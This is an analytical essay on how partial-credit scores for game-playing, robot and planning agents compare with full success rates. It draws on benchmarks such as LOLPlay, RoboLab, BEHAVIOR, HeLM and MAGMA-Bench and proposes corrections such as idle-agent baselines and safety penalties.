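*LOLPlay*, from November 2026, tests general-purpose models on 36 tasks in League of Legends. In each task, the agent plays a different character with a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. The tasks have 82 checked sub-goals in total. In one task, the agent has nine minutes to reach level 6, learn the character's most powerful ability and raise its maximum health by at least 350.

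The agent receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions, and the game keeps running while the model decides what to do. A program then checks the sub-goals against the game's records, which the agent cannot see. Two experienced players completed all 36 tasks under the same limits, so the low scores are not due to impossible tasks.

The study covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The agents attempted each task once in each of the nine settings, for 324 runs in total. They completed the task in 40 runs (12.3%) and had a sub-goal score of 28.8%.

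Of the 284 failed runs, 176 met no sub-goals. The other 108 met about half of theirs on average, so the gap between the two scores comes from a minority of failures.

*LOLPlay* sorts the tasks into six families, and the gap differs widely between them:

| Family | Tasks | Sub-goals | Sub-goal score | Full success | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (collecting resources, buying items) | 6 | 7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 0.9 |
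| Development (levels, abilities) | 9 | 26 | 55.5% | 23.5% | 32.0 |
| Sustain (health, mana, survival) | 7 | 18 | 27.0% | 0% | 27.0 |
| Combat | 6 | 13 | 12.0% | 3.7% | 8.3 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 8 | 13.9% | 0% | 13.9 |
| Map objectives (towers, monsters) | 5 | 10 | 3.7% | 0% | 3.7 |

The two scores are closest on economy and map objectives, but the agents did far better on economy. Five of the six economy tasks have only one sub-goal, so the agent either finishes the task or earns nothing. The map tasks average two sub-goals each, but the agents met almost none of them. They earned credit on only one map task, where five of the nine runs met one of the three sub-goals.

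Development tasks left much more room for partial credit because they have nearly three sub-goals each, and the agents met more than half of them. In the sustain family, agents finished no tasks but met 27.0% of the sub-goals, partly because some only require the character to stay alive or keep its health up.

The sub-goal score can rise while the number of completed tasks stays the same. GPT-6 Astra finished nine tasks at low effort and nine at medium effort, but its sub-goal score rose from 37.7% to 40.3%. At medium effort, it finished two tasks on which it had earned nothing at low effort. It also failed two tasks that it had finished at low effort, but still earned 67% and 50% on them.

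Exchanging two completed tasks for two others therefore added about three points to the sub-goal score. On the other 32 tasks, Astra did slightly worse overall. *LOLPlay* describes the higher score as a gain in partial progress, and the average did rise, but scores on most tasks did not. With one run per task, the whole difference could also be due to chance. At high effort, both measures fell, to six completed tasks and a sub-goal score of 33.7%.

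### RoboLab

Yang and colleagues released RoboLab in April 2026. It has 120 tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves objects on a table. They tested five models trained on recordings of a real robot. The best, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model π0.5, had a full success rate of 28.0% and a score of 0.43.

RoboLab's score gives credit for smaller steps than the Q-score does. It divides a task into subtasks, each of which typically involves moving one object to its destination. It then divides each subtask into events: grasping the object, holding it over the destination, letting go, and having it end up in place. All events count equally unless the evaluator changes the weights, and a finished episode scores 1.

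Yang and colleagues rate a task's difficulty by adding its number of subtasks to a value for the hardest skill it requires. The results for π0.5 were:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Score | Full success | Score in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 64 | 0.39 | 29.7% | 0.13 |
| Moderate | 39 | 0.51 | 31.5% | 0.28 |
| Complex | 17 | 0.44 | 13.5% | 0.35 |

π0.5 had a higher partial-credit score on complex tasks than on simple ones, but its full success rate on complex tasks was less than half its rate on simple ones. Complex tasks have more subtasks, so a robot has more chances to earn credit before it fails.

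Yang and colleagues take the score of 0.44 on complex tasks to mean that the robot reaches nearly half of the milestones, and say that current models often partly understand a task but fail in its final stages. But that score includes the finished episodes, which each count as 1. The failed episodes averaged 0.35, and that average doesn't show that the failures came late. The robot might have put a third of the objects in place and ignored the rest, or it might have picked up every object and dropped it in the wrong place, failing in the middle of every subtask.

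The same study shows that counting sub-goals can overstate a task's difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that success generally fell as the number of subtasks rose. But π0.5 fully completed about 20% of episodes with seven subtasks, with a score of 0.68, and none at the lengths on either side.

That recovery doesn't show that π0.5 can handle long tasks, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as better long-horizon reasoning. Most of the results at seven subtasks come from one task, putting cubes and blocks into a bin, which repeats nearly the same movement with simple shapes. The order doesn't matter, and unlike in Minecraft's diamond task, the robot can fail at one step, such as picking up a cube, and still do the next.

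### When the gap is wide

The two scores differ widely when an agent often fails after meeting most of the sub-goals, as π0.5 did more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. They are close if the agent completes nearly every task, or if its failed attempts meet almost no sub-goals.

The number of sub-goals also limits the gap, because an unfinished episode misses at least one. With equal weights, the gap is always zero for tasks with one sub-goal and at most 50 points for tasks with two, but it can reach 90 points for tasks with ten. One benchmark may therefore have a wider gap than another only because its designers listed more sub-goals per task.

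A wide gap also doesn't show which of the two numbers is misleading. One *LOLPlay* task has six sub-goals. The agent must land the killing blow on at least ten minions or monsters, reach level 4, and meet four requirements about how it spends its ability points. The two GPT models failed this task five times, each time meeting five of the six sub-goals, for a sub-goal score of 83%.

The missing sub-goal was probably the killing blows, because agents passed only 10 of the benchmark's 144 checks of this kind. If so, 83% overstates the competence of an agent that could manage its character's abilities but could not fight well enough. If the agent instead misplaced one ability point, it had nearly completed the task, and a full success rate of zero is harsh. The two scores would be the same in either case, so an evaluator has to check which sub-goal the agent missed.

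The gap also doesn't reveal an error that affects both scores. The fourth-placed system in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had a Q-score of 0.641 and a full success rate of 45.4% in its developers' public results, but only 0.498 and 32.0% on the held-out test. The gap only narrowed from 19 points to 18. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* attributes the lower held-out scores partly to a memory limit, which forced the developers to replace the model that supervises the robot with a much smaller one.

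The smaller model probably explains only part of the drop. The developers' best public Q-score without a supervising model was 0.604, while their separate held-out entry without one scored 0.495. The held-out test does not seem to have been much harder in general, since He and colleagues' system scored 0.613 on the public set and 0.615 on the held-out one. The fourth-placed team compiled its public results from selected evaluation records, which may have raised both scores.

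## Which sub-goals can be met without the skill they are meant to show?

An agent can earn partial credit without using the skill a sub-goal is meant to test. Some sub-goals are already met at the start and stay met unless the agent disturbs them. Teammates or events in the environment can satisfy others. An agent can also get credit for steps done in the wrong order, or for an end state it reached by breaking something.

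### Credit for staying out of trouble

*LOLPlay*, the League of Legends benchmark, divides its 82 sub-goals into three types. The 63 achievement checks require the agent to gain something, such as a level, an item or a kill. The 13 avoidance checks set limits, such as dying at most once or leaving an ability unlearned. The six preservation checks require the character to be alive or to have enough health or mana left. Characters start the match at full health and with no deaths, so all 19 avoidance and preservation checks are true before the agent does anything.

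The table adds up each model's results over its three levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Achievement | Avoidance | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 of 189 (38.1%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56 of 189 (29.6%) | 12 of 39 (30.8%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 16 of 189 (8.5%) | 27 of 39 (69.2%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) |
| All | 144 of 567 (25.4%) | 53 of 117 (45.3%) | 46 of 54 (85.2%) |

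Of the 243 checks that agents passed, 99 (41%) were avoidance or preservation checks. For DeepSeek, the share was 43 of 59 (73%). It passed the fewest achievement checks and the most avoidance checks, probably because a character that seldom fights is less likely to die.

In one task, the character Malphite has nine minutes to reach level 5 while dying at most once. DeepSeek, at low effort, sent 104 commands, 101 of them right-clicks. Malphite ended the run at level 1 near his own base, and DeepSeek scored 50% because he had not died. Sol at every effort level, and Astra at low effort, met neither condition and scored 0%.

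DeepSeek had the highest sub-goal score on the six combat tasks, at 25% against 11% for Astra and 0% for Sol, although no agent killed an enemy champion in any of them. All of DeepSeek's credit came from sub-goals that limited deaths, whereas Astra completed the Malphite task twice.

DeepSeek also often reached its 100-response limit before time ran out. In the 55 runs where this happened at low or medium effort, it passed only 5 of 93 achievement checks, but 23 of 30 avoidance and preservation checks.

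Robot benchmarks can have the same problem. The Q-score formula in the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* also counts goal predicates that were already true at the start. If the kitchen cabinet started closed, a robot that never moved would score 0.25 for rearranging the kitchen. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that 80% of episodes in a tool-hanging task scored exactly one third, the lowest possible partial-credit score for that task. The researchers logged partial credit but left it out of their results because it added little to the count of objects handled successfully.

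### Results the agent did not produce

Some of LOLPlay's achievement checks can also give an agent credit it did not earn. The checks for destroying a tower pass even if computer-controlled minions on the agent's side land the final blow. No run passed a tower check, so this did not inflate any scores, but it could inflate the scores of agents that survive longer.

Level checks may have been easier to pass without the skill they were meant to show. In League of Legends, a character gains experience when enemy minions die nearby, whoever kills them. That probably helps explain why agents passed 52 of 108 level checks even though they rarely landed enough killing blows.

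Even when the agent did cause the result, the check may not show how. In a task to raise a character's maximum health by at least 350, Astra raised it by 795, but *LOLPlay* notes that the check cannot show how much of the gain came from the character's most powerful ability and how much from levels and purchases. For software agents, *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes goals that hold at the end from those that hold because of a change the agent made last.

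### Wrong order and failure to stop

*HeLM* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested four systems on five tasks that require a real robot arm to remember what it has done. In one task, the robot has to press three coloured buttons in a given order. The sub-goal score is the share of required actions that the robot completed, regardless of order. If the instruction is red, green, blue and the robot presses red, red, blue, it scores two thirds. The strict rate counts a trial as a success only if the robot completes every action in the right order and then stops.

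| System | How it remembers | Sub-goal score | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeLM | Written notes | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Keyframe-HLP | Stored images | 72.9% | 29.3% |
| PCMB-π0 | Compressed visual history | 39.5% | 0% |
| Naïve-π0 | No memory | 16.7% | 0% |

Another task is to press a button a given number of times and then stop. A robot that never stops pressing meets every sub-goal without being able to count. Keyframe-HLP failed every trial under the strict rate. In a follow-up that required more presses than its training had included, it scored 100% on sub-goals even though it failed to stop.

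Despite its low strict rate, it passed 86.7% of trials of the coloured-button task, but it passed none of the trials in which it had to open drawers until it found a toy hamburger. The two π0 systems scored zero partly because neither can signal that it has finished, but Kim and colleagues report that both also failed to follow the required sequence.

Kim and colleagues defend the partial score by arguing that the strict rate puts most of the baselines at or near zero, which hides where they fail. They record order and stopping errors separately, which is reasonable if readers see those records next to the score. But 72.9% alone gives a poor idea of how often Keyframe-HLP did what it was told.

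An evaluator could also score whether the agent acts in the right order and stops correctly. In LOLPlay, the character Warwick must kill a monster and then destroy a tower, and doing them in that order is a third sub-goal. An agent that did both in the wrong order would score 67% rather than 100%. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) counts an episode as successful only if the agent reaches the final goal and stops correctly.

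### End states reached by damaging something

Rasouli and colleagues, whose kitchen robot earned credit for a mixer it had dropped, propose a safety Q-score, which removes the credit for objects that the robot mishandled:

$$sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

The $g_i$ are the same as in the Q-score. The placement indicator $p_i$ is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle or a mug, tilts more than 30 degrees from its original orientation. The handling indicator $h_i$ is 0 if the robot drops or mishandles a critical object (an electrical device, a fragile item, a non-empty container, or cooked food). Each indicator is otherwise 1, so a single fault removes all credit for that sub-goal. In the kitchen, the mixer's $h_i$ is 0, so the score falls from 0.75 to $2/4 = 0.5$.

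A second score, seQ, adds $M$ sub-goals for support objects, such as tables and chopping boards, that the robot uses but that are not part of the goal:

$$seQ = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j}{N+M}$$

Here $s_j$ is 0 if the robot moves support object $j$ more than 10 centimetres or creates a hazard with it, for instance by knocking it to the floor. Touching the object is allowed. In a lunchbox task with six predicates and two support objects, the robot met four predicates and left the box in place but dropped the chopping board. Its seQ was $(4+1)/(6+2) = 0.625$, compared with a Q-score of 0.67.

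Rasouli and colleagues reran the two best policies from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge on 20 moderately difficult tasks. The last column shows what seQ would have been if the robot had left every support object undisturbed.

| Policy | Q | sQ | seQ | seQ, support objects undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 0.256 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.395 |
| Comet | 0.192 | 0.173 | 0.304 | 0.338 |

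The safety penalty lowered the average Q-score by 7% for the first policy and 10% for the second. The drop was much larger on some tasks. For example, on rearranging the kitchen, the Robot Learning Collective's score fell from 0.275 to 0.175, and Comet's fell from 0.200 to 0.050.

A robot can mishandle objects often and still receive a small penalty. When cooking bacon, Comet averaged 4.8 violations involving target objects, but its Q and sQ were both 0.057. If a robot drops an object and never gets it to its destination, that sub-goal earns no credit, so there is none to remove. The difference between Q and sQ therefore measures how much of the credit involved mishandling, and the number of violations is a better guide to how much damage the robot did.

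The second safety score, seQ, has the opposite problem. It is meant to penalise more kinds of damage, but it is higher than the ordinary Q-score for both policies because each support object the robot leaves alone earns credit. On the cabbage-cooking task, the Robot Learning Collective's robot met none of the goal predicates but had a seQ of 0.389. A robot that never moved would have scored 0.556, more than either policy. Comparing the last two columns is more useful because it isolates the credit lost by disturbing support objects.

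The rankings in the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2025 and the BEHAVIOR Challenge rules for 2026 include none of these penalties. Their secondary measures, which cover time and distance moved, are used only to break ties.

### Subtracting what an idle agent would earn

A do-nothing baseline is the score earned by an agent that takes no useful action. If an idle agent scores $B$ on the same tasks, an evaluator can correct the sub-goal score as follows:

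$$Q_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{Q-B}{1-B}$$

An idle agent now scores 0, and an agent that meets every sub-goal still scores 1. Suppose a task has four sub-goals, two of which are true at the start, so $B = 0.5$. An agent that keeps both and meets a third has $Q = 0.75$ and a corrected score of 0.5. An agent that breaks one and meets no new ones has $Q = 0.25$ and a corrected score of −0.5.

LOLPlay's nine settings do not include an idle agent, but we can estimate how one would score from the task list. A character that stood safely in its base until time ran out, and was not removed for inactivity, would pass all 19 avoidance and preservation checks and fail the rest, for a sub-goal score of 20.2%. The true figure may be slightly higher, because players receive gold over time and two tasks check how much they have left.

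| Setting | Sub-goal score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 40.3% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, low effort | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, medium effort | 20.0% | −0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, high effort | 18.1% | −2.7% |

By this estimate, DeepSeek did about as well as a character that never left its base. But the correction understates what Astra achieved, because its characters often went out and died. They lost credit that an idle character would have kept, and the formula subtracts that loss from their achievements. Reporting achievement checks separately avoids this problem. Astra passed 38.1% of them and DeepSeek 8.5%, while an idle agent would pass almost none.

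The formula also breaks down if an idle agent passes the whole task, because $1-B$ is then zero. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found such tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer wants a refund on a ticket that may be non-refundable. If the ticket is non-refundable, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that never responds also leaves it unchanged. These tasks were scored pass or fail, so all-or-nothing scoring does not solve the problem when every requirement is to leave something unchanged.

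Designers can check for tasks that don't require the intended skill before they publish a benchmark. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on software failures, runs an idle agent and a scripted solution on all 17 of its tasks. The idle agent scored 0 on every one, and the scripted solution scored 1.

### Preservation is still a requirement

Preservation checks still belong in evaluations. *LOLPlay* rightly calls them "legitimate task requirements". A robot that makes lunch but breaks the plates has not done its job, and an airline agent that leaves the records unchanged may have acted correctly.

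A preservation check is evidence of skill only if the agent did something that put the condition at risk. For example, staying alive shows skill if the agent was in a fight, but not if it stayed in its base. When a task also requires an achievement, scoring only full success already handles this well, because the agent has to do both in the same episode. Partial credit needs an additional rule, and benchmarks outside household robotics offer several.

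*ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, excludes a goal that was already satisfied from the progress average, but counts it as zero if the agent breaks it. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents that write documentation, has some "guardrails" that lose the agent a point if violated and earn nothing if respected. If the limit on deaths in the Malphite task worked this way, DeepSeek's run would score 0. So would a run that reached level 5 but exceeded the limit, which may be too harsh if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can level up at all.

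*EmbodiedLab* (2026) solves this more neatly by nesting its milestones. Its robots take measurements with laboratory equipment, and afterwards they must put back every part that the objective does not use. Restoring the bench is the last of six milestones, so a robot gets credit for it only after a sufficiently accurate measurement, not for leaving the bench untouched.

### Checking events as well as final states

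Some violations cannot be seen in the final state. In one *Mind2Act World* task, the agent fails if a ball leaves its circle, even if it later rolls back. A repeated action earns credit only if it meets a new requirement, so an agent cannot gain more points by pressing the same button again.

Checking events does not always make a test stricter. *OpenRUA* (2026) checks every simulation step and records a success if the goal is met at any step, even if the state changes afterwards. This rule suits a test of whether the robot can close a cabinet door at all, but not a test of whether it leaves the kitchen in order.

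Designers of event checks must also decide which events matter. *Mind2Act World* treats turning over a mismatched pair in a matching task as valid exploration, and Rasouli and colleagues allow contact with furniture. Counting every collision or wrong guess as a violation would penalise agents for trying things, which they often have to do in an unfamiliar environment.

### Adding a zero-violation score

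Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, score software agents using both partial credit and a yes-or-no score called Perfect. A language model reads the log of a run and marks each item on a checklist as met, not met or undecidable. The partial score is the share of decidable items that the agent met, and Perfect is 1 only if no item is marked as not met. If an agent meets nine of ten items and the tenth is marked as not met, its partial score is 0.9 but its Perfect score is 0, so a single serious failure is visible even when the partial score is high. All four idle runs that they checked had a partial score of zero.

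A run can be rated Perfect without fully succeeding, because its log may not show the fault that matters. In one run, the log supported all nine checklist items, but the benchmark's official test rejected the agent's saved file. Perfect matched the official result in only 66.4% of 4,455 runs.

In a simulator that can check every predicate, a zero-violation score based on the same checklist would equal the full success rate. The score becomes useful if the checklist also includes damage. A robot that dropped the mixer but still put all three appliances away and closed the cabinet would have a Q-score of 1 and count as a full success, yet it would fail a zero-violation test that included dropped objects. The checklist also has to include the task's own requirements, because a robot that never moved would pass a test that only looked for damage.

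## How can planning be scored apart from execution?

When a robot leaves a cabinet door open, it may have failed at planning, by choosing the wrong steps, putting them in the wrong order or stopping at the wrong moment. It may also have failed at execution, by choosing a suitable step but not carrying it out. A score based on the final state does not distinguish between these failures.

If an agent can succeed only with a valid plan, its full success rate is the product of two rates:

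$$F = P(\text{valid plan}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{valid plan})$$

An agent that always plans correctly but fails to carry out half of its plans finishes 50% of its tasks. So does an agent that carries out every plan but plans correctly only half the time. A better gripper would help only the first agent.

Evaluators can score planning separately from execution by grading the plan itself, regardless of how the robot carries it out. Alternatively, they can give all agents the same skills, so that differences in the results come from how the agents use them.

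### Two success rates for one robot

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) reported separate success rates for planning and execution for SayCan, a system that used a language model to choose steps for a one-armed kitchen robot. At each step, the language model rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the instruction, and a second model estimated how likely each skill was to work in the current situation. SayCan ran the skill with the highest product of the two numbers, and repeated the process until it chose "done".

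Three people judged whether the chosen sequence of skills could fulfill the instruction, regardless of whether the robot performed it successfully. Three people also watched the robot and judged whether it completed the task. In both cases, two of the three had to agree. The tests took place in a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, and in a real office kitchen.

| Instructions | Kitchen | Valid plan | Task achieved |
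|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | Mock | 84% | 74% |
| All 101 | Real | 81% | 60% |
| 15 that spell out the request | Mock | 93% | 87% |
| 15 that spell out the request | Real | 93% | 47% |
| 15 long-horizon requests | Either | 73% | 47% |

The instructions that spell out the request, such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter", show why the second rate is useful. SayCan planned 14 of the 15 correctly in both kitchens, but the robot completed 13 in the mock kitchen and only 7 in the real one, so the drop came from execution. On the long-horizon requests, planning was also a problem. Ahn and colleagues attribute most of the failures there to the language model stopping too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects.

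*RT-1* (2022), which introduced a new robot controller, gives an even clearer example. Its researchers paired SayCan's planner with three controllers and tested them on long tasks in two kitchens. The plans were valid 87% of the time in every case, but the robots' success rates varied enormously:

| Controller | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gato | 33% | 0% |
| BC-Z | 53% | 13% |
| RT-1 | 67% | 67% |

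With Gato in the second kitchen, a planner that was right 87% of the time would have looked useless.

### Grading the written plan

Human raters are slow, so some researchers grade plans with a program. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, did this for a Minecraft planner. They first built a graph of goals, such as "craft planks", from the Minecraft wiki and the game's recipes, and linked each goal to its prerequisites. For a given task, their system retrieves the tree of prerequisites, adds up the materials and asks a language model to write a plan. They use four scores:

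- **Goal satisfaction** is 1 if the plan could achieve the task when carried out, and 0 otherwise. The plan must obtain every tool and material in a workable order.
- **Soundness** checks that each step is a real action whose preconditions hold. "Mine a wooden sword" would fail.
- **Completeness** is the share of the required tools and materials that the plan obtains, capped at 1.
- **Efficiency** is the smallest possible number of steps divided by the number in the plan. A plan with fewer steps than the minimum scores 0, because it cannot work.

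One plan for a diamond axe included the step "smelt diamond", which isn't a valid action in the game, so it was unsound. Two others initially made three or four sticks when the task needed eight, so they were incomplete.

Completeness is a sub-goal score for plans, and it can overstate competence just as much. When Leung and colleagues withheld the list of materials, one set of 66 plans by the language model Llama 3.2 had an average completeness of 0.82, but only 32% of the plans could have achieved their task. Soundness may also be a partial score in practice. Leung and colleagues define it as 0 or 1 for each plan, but they report averages such as 0.998, which 66 yes-or-no scores cannot produce. They probably averaged the share of valid steps.

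Given the full prerequisite tree and the list of materials, Llama produced 66 plans, all of which satisfied their goals. In the game, the agent used STEVE-1, a controller that follows text instructions, and completed 96% of attempts at wooden items, 66% at diamond items and 49% at redstone devices (the game's version of electrical parts).

The perfect plan score is not enough to attribute the whole difference to STEVE-1. The program checks each plan against the same tree that the language model received, so a perfect score means that the model followed the tree. If the tree is wrong, a plan that follows it will also be wrong but still pass. Such errors are possible, since some smelting goals left out the fuel when the researchers built a graph from looser text.

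### Comparing a plan with an expert's

*BAR* (2025), a paper on another Minecraft planner, compares each plan with a reference written by three experienced players. Accuracy is the share of steps that match the reference at the same position. For the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, a step is correct only if the step before it also matches. Edit distance is the number of step insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the plan into the reference.

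These measures can give very different scores to the same plan. If a plan starts with one unnecessary step and is otherwise perfect, every later step is in the wrong position and accuracy can fall to zero, but the edit distance is only 1. The ranking of planners also depended on the measure. On gold tasks, a method called Plan-and-Solve had higher accuracy than GPT-4 prompted to reason step by step (63% against 53%), but a lower F1 score (60% against 74%).

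None of the three measures tests whether the plan works. For example, a plan that omits the iron pickaxe is only one edit away from the reference, but it will never produce a diamond. Conversely, a working plan may look very different from the reference because it reaches the goal by another route.

*BAR* addresses the second problem by selecting 53 tasks that it treats as having only one correct plan. In a few tasks where the order is flexible, it puts the steps in a standard order before comparing them, for instance by placing the crafting table before the sticks. This is reasonable for recipes, but it rules out most open-ended goals, such as building a modern house with a swimming pool, because they have no single correct plan.

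### Four planning abilities

Even a reliable plan score doesn't show why a plan is bad. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) splits planning into four modules. A language model handles one module at a time, and existing data or conventional software handles the others.

- **Goal interpretation** turns an English instruction into a formal goal. Asked for the goal of the task "Drink", GPT-4o included an open freezer, which is at most a step along the way.
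- **Sub-goal decomposition** turns a formal goal into a sequence of intermediate states. One common error is to ask for something that is already true, such as opening a box that is already open. A search program finds actions that link the states, so that a simulator can test the result.
- **Action sequencing** turns the goal directly into a list of actions. Models often left out a necessary step, such as opening a closed container before taking something out of it, or standing up before walking.
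- **Transition modelling** states what each action requires and what it changes. A model might omit the requirement that a person must hold the toothbrush before brushing their teeth.

Li and colleagues tested 18 language models on 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, the predecessor of BEHAVIOR-1K, and 338 instructions from VirtualHome, another household simulator. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on BEHAVIOR. Its action sequences achieved the goal in 81% of tasks, but its sub-goal sequences did so in 60%. Breaking a task into sub-goals was therefore no easier than planning the actions directly. Missing steps were the main error in BEHAVIOR action sequences for most of the models they analysed in detail, and affected 36% of GPT-4o's plans.

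One of the scores for transition modelling can reward a mistake. A conventional planning program searches for a plan using the model's description of the actions, and the model succeeds if the program finds one. But leaving requirements out of the description makes a plan easier to find. On VirtualHome, the program found a plan 92% of the time using Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions, although their F1 score against the experts' descriptions was only 34%. Li and colleagues warn that such plans may not work in the actual environment.

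The 2024 results are now out of date. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, describe a competition on the same four modules, with a hidden test set that included new tasks. The *Embodied Agent Interface Challenge @ CVPR 2026* used the modules again. The table compares o1-preview's original scores with those of the 2025 winner, a team called AxisTilted2:

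| Module | Measure | BEHAVIOR, 2024 | BEHAVIOR, 2025 | VirtualHome, 2024 | VirtualHome, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | F1 | 81.6% | 99.6% | 42.7% | 65.4% |
| Sub-goal decomposition | Goal achieved | 60.0% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| Action sequencing | Goal achieved | 81.0% | 98.0% | 65.2% | 82.6% |
| Transition modelling | Plan found | 89.0% | 99.0% | 72.4% | 99.8% |

The winning BEHAVIOR model had 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small for a language model. To train it, the team had a larger model answer practice tasks, ran the official checker on its answers, and sent any errors back for correction up to eight times. The small model then learned from the corrected answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training, achieved the goal in 72% of the BEHAVIOR action-sequencing tasks.

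This raises some doubt about what the lower scores measured. Bao and colleagues report that the leading teams thought large models struggled mainly with following the simulator's formatting rules and physical constraints, rather than with a lack of general knowledge. In the 2024 test, for example, every model's goal for "cleaning sneakers" lost credit for not stating that the shoes were on the floor, a detail a person might well leave out too.

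### A valid plan for which body?

Anyone who grades a plan has to know which robot will carry it out, because a plan that is valid for one robot may be impossible for another. Ahn and colleagues' robot had one arm, so to take chips from a drawer and close it, it had to put the chips on the counter, close the drawer and pick the chips up again. A two-armed robot could skip putting the chips down and picking them up again.

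SayCan's plans also depended on estimates of which robot skills would work. When Ahn and colleagues removed those estimates, the share of valid plans fell from 84% to 67%. On instructions that tested whether the plan suited the current situation, it fell from 64% to 18%. The raters' planning scores therefore partly measured knowledge of the robot's abilities.

Plan scores usually record whether a step is possible in principle, which is much less demanding than whether this robot can do it. In a test with drawers, SayCan's plans were valid for all 21 requests, but the robot completed only a third of them. The symbolic tests require even less. In Li and colleagues' study, a plan counts as an "execution success" if it contains no impossible step, and no robot arm has to grasp anything.

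In 2025, a small language model could plan 98% of the BEHAVIOR tasks in this sense, while the best robot in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge finished 12.4% of its episodes. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different and nobody gave the robot those plans, but it suggests that writing a valid list of steps was not the main obstacle.

### Giving every agent the same skills

Bernat and colleagues' MAGMA-Bench (October 2026) uses simulated robots but doesn't require the agent to control their movements. The agent calls ready-made skills such as "take" and "put", and conventional motion-planning software moves the arms. A "detect" skill returns a list of objects, so the agent doesn't have to interpret camera images either. The agent still has to decide which robot should do what, and when.

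The benchmark has 99 task specifications in 12 settings, including a warehouse, a laundry and a coffee station. Each specification has a clean version and one to four versions with disruptions. In these, the user may change the instructions, skills may fail, or an urgent job may interrupt the current one, and some versions combine these disruptions. Each version is worded in three ways, which gives 1,254 episodes.

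The researchers report three scores. Two of them, success rate and goal completion, are the full success rate and the sub-goal score. The third, conditional robustness, is the share of clean successes that the agent repeats under disruption $p$:

$$CR_p = \frac{\text{tasks completed both in the clean version and under } p}{\text{tasks completed in the clean version}}$$

If an agent completes 50 tasks in clean runs and 35 of them when skills fail, its conditional robustness is 70%. An agent that completes only 5 tasks in clean runs and 4 of them when skills fail scores 80%, even though it is far less useful. Bernat and colleagues therefore recommend reading this score alongside the success rate.

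They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on 261,646 examples of correct decisions. The table shows its results by horizon. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average share of sub-goals the model completed in failed episodes.

| Skills needed | Goal completion | Success rate | Progress in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 80% | 73% | 28% |
| 16–30 | 67% | 39% | 45% |
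| 31–45 | 53% | 32% | 30% |
| 46–65 | 53% | 30% | 33% |
| 66–90 | 37% | 22% | 20% |

The two scores are close on the shortest missions and furthest apart on the next group, where the model completed two thirds of the sub-goals but only two fifths of the missions. The gap narrows on the longest missions because the model makes less progress in the episodes it fails. The model does not control any motors, so poor motor control cannot explain any of these gaps. Some of the failures follow from the scheduled faults, which the model had to notice and work around without having seen any in training.

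Even with shared skills, the test measures more than planning. Before fine-tuning, the model completed 2% of the shortest missions. Fine-tuning taught it both to plan the tasks and to issue commands in the required form, and Bernat and colleagues don't claim to know which accounts for the improvement.

### Keeping track of unfinished work

With the skills fixed, the researchers could look more closely at planning failures. They suspected that agents lose track of what they have done and what remains. To test this, they had one copy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b summarise the state of the task and another choose actions from that summary. This pair did worse than a single copy that read the whole history.

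They then replaced the first copy with an accurate list of completed and remaining goals, omitting goals the user had not yet mentioned. With this list, the second copy did better than the single model, which suggests that the model can use an accurate record of the task but has trouble producing one. This method, called oracle replacement, swaps one part of an agent for a perfect version and can also locate other kinds of failure.

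Success also fell when the model saw less of the history. On clean episodes, gpt-oss-20b succeeded 5.7% of the time with the full history, 3.0% with the last 32 messages and 1.0% with the last eight. The differences amount to few episodes because the rates are so low, but they all point in the same direction.

Interruptions require the same kind of record, because the agent has to return to a job it put aside. In episodes with several robots, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 12 opportunities to resume and complete an interrupted job and failed every time. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 12 of 21. Qwen also wrongly reassigned or cancelled robots in 22 of 27 decisions about interruptions, while GPT-6.1 Sol made no such errors.

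Testing with only one robot would have hidden much of the gap between the two models. On clean tasks with one robot, Qwen scored 68% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74%. With two or three robots, Qwen fell to 11% and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 74%.

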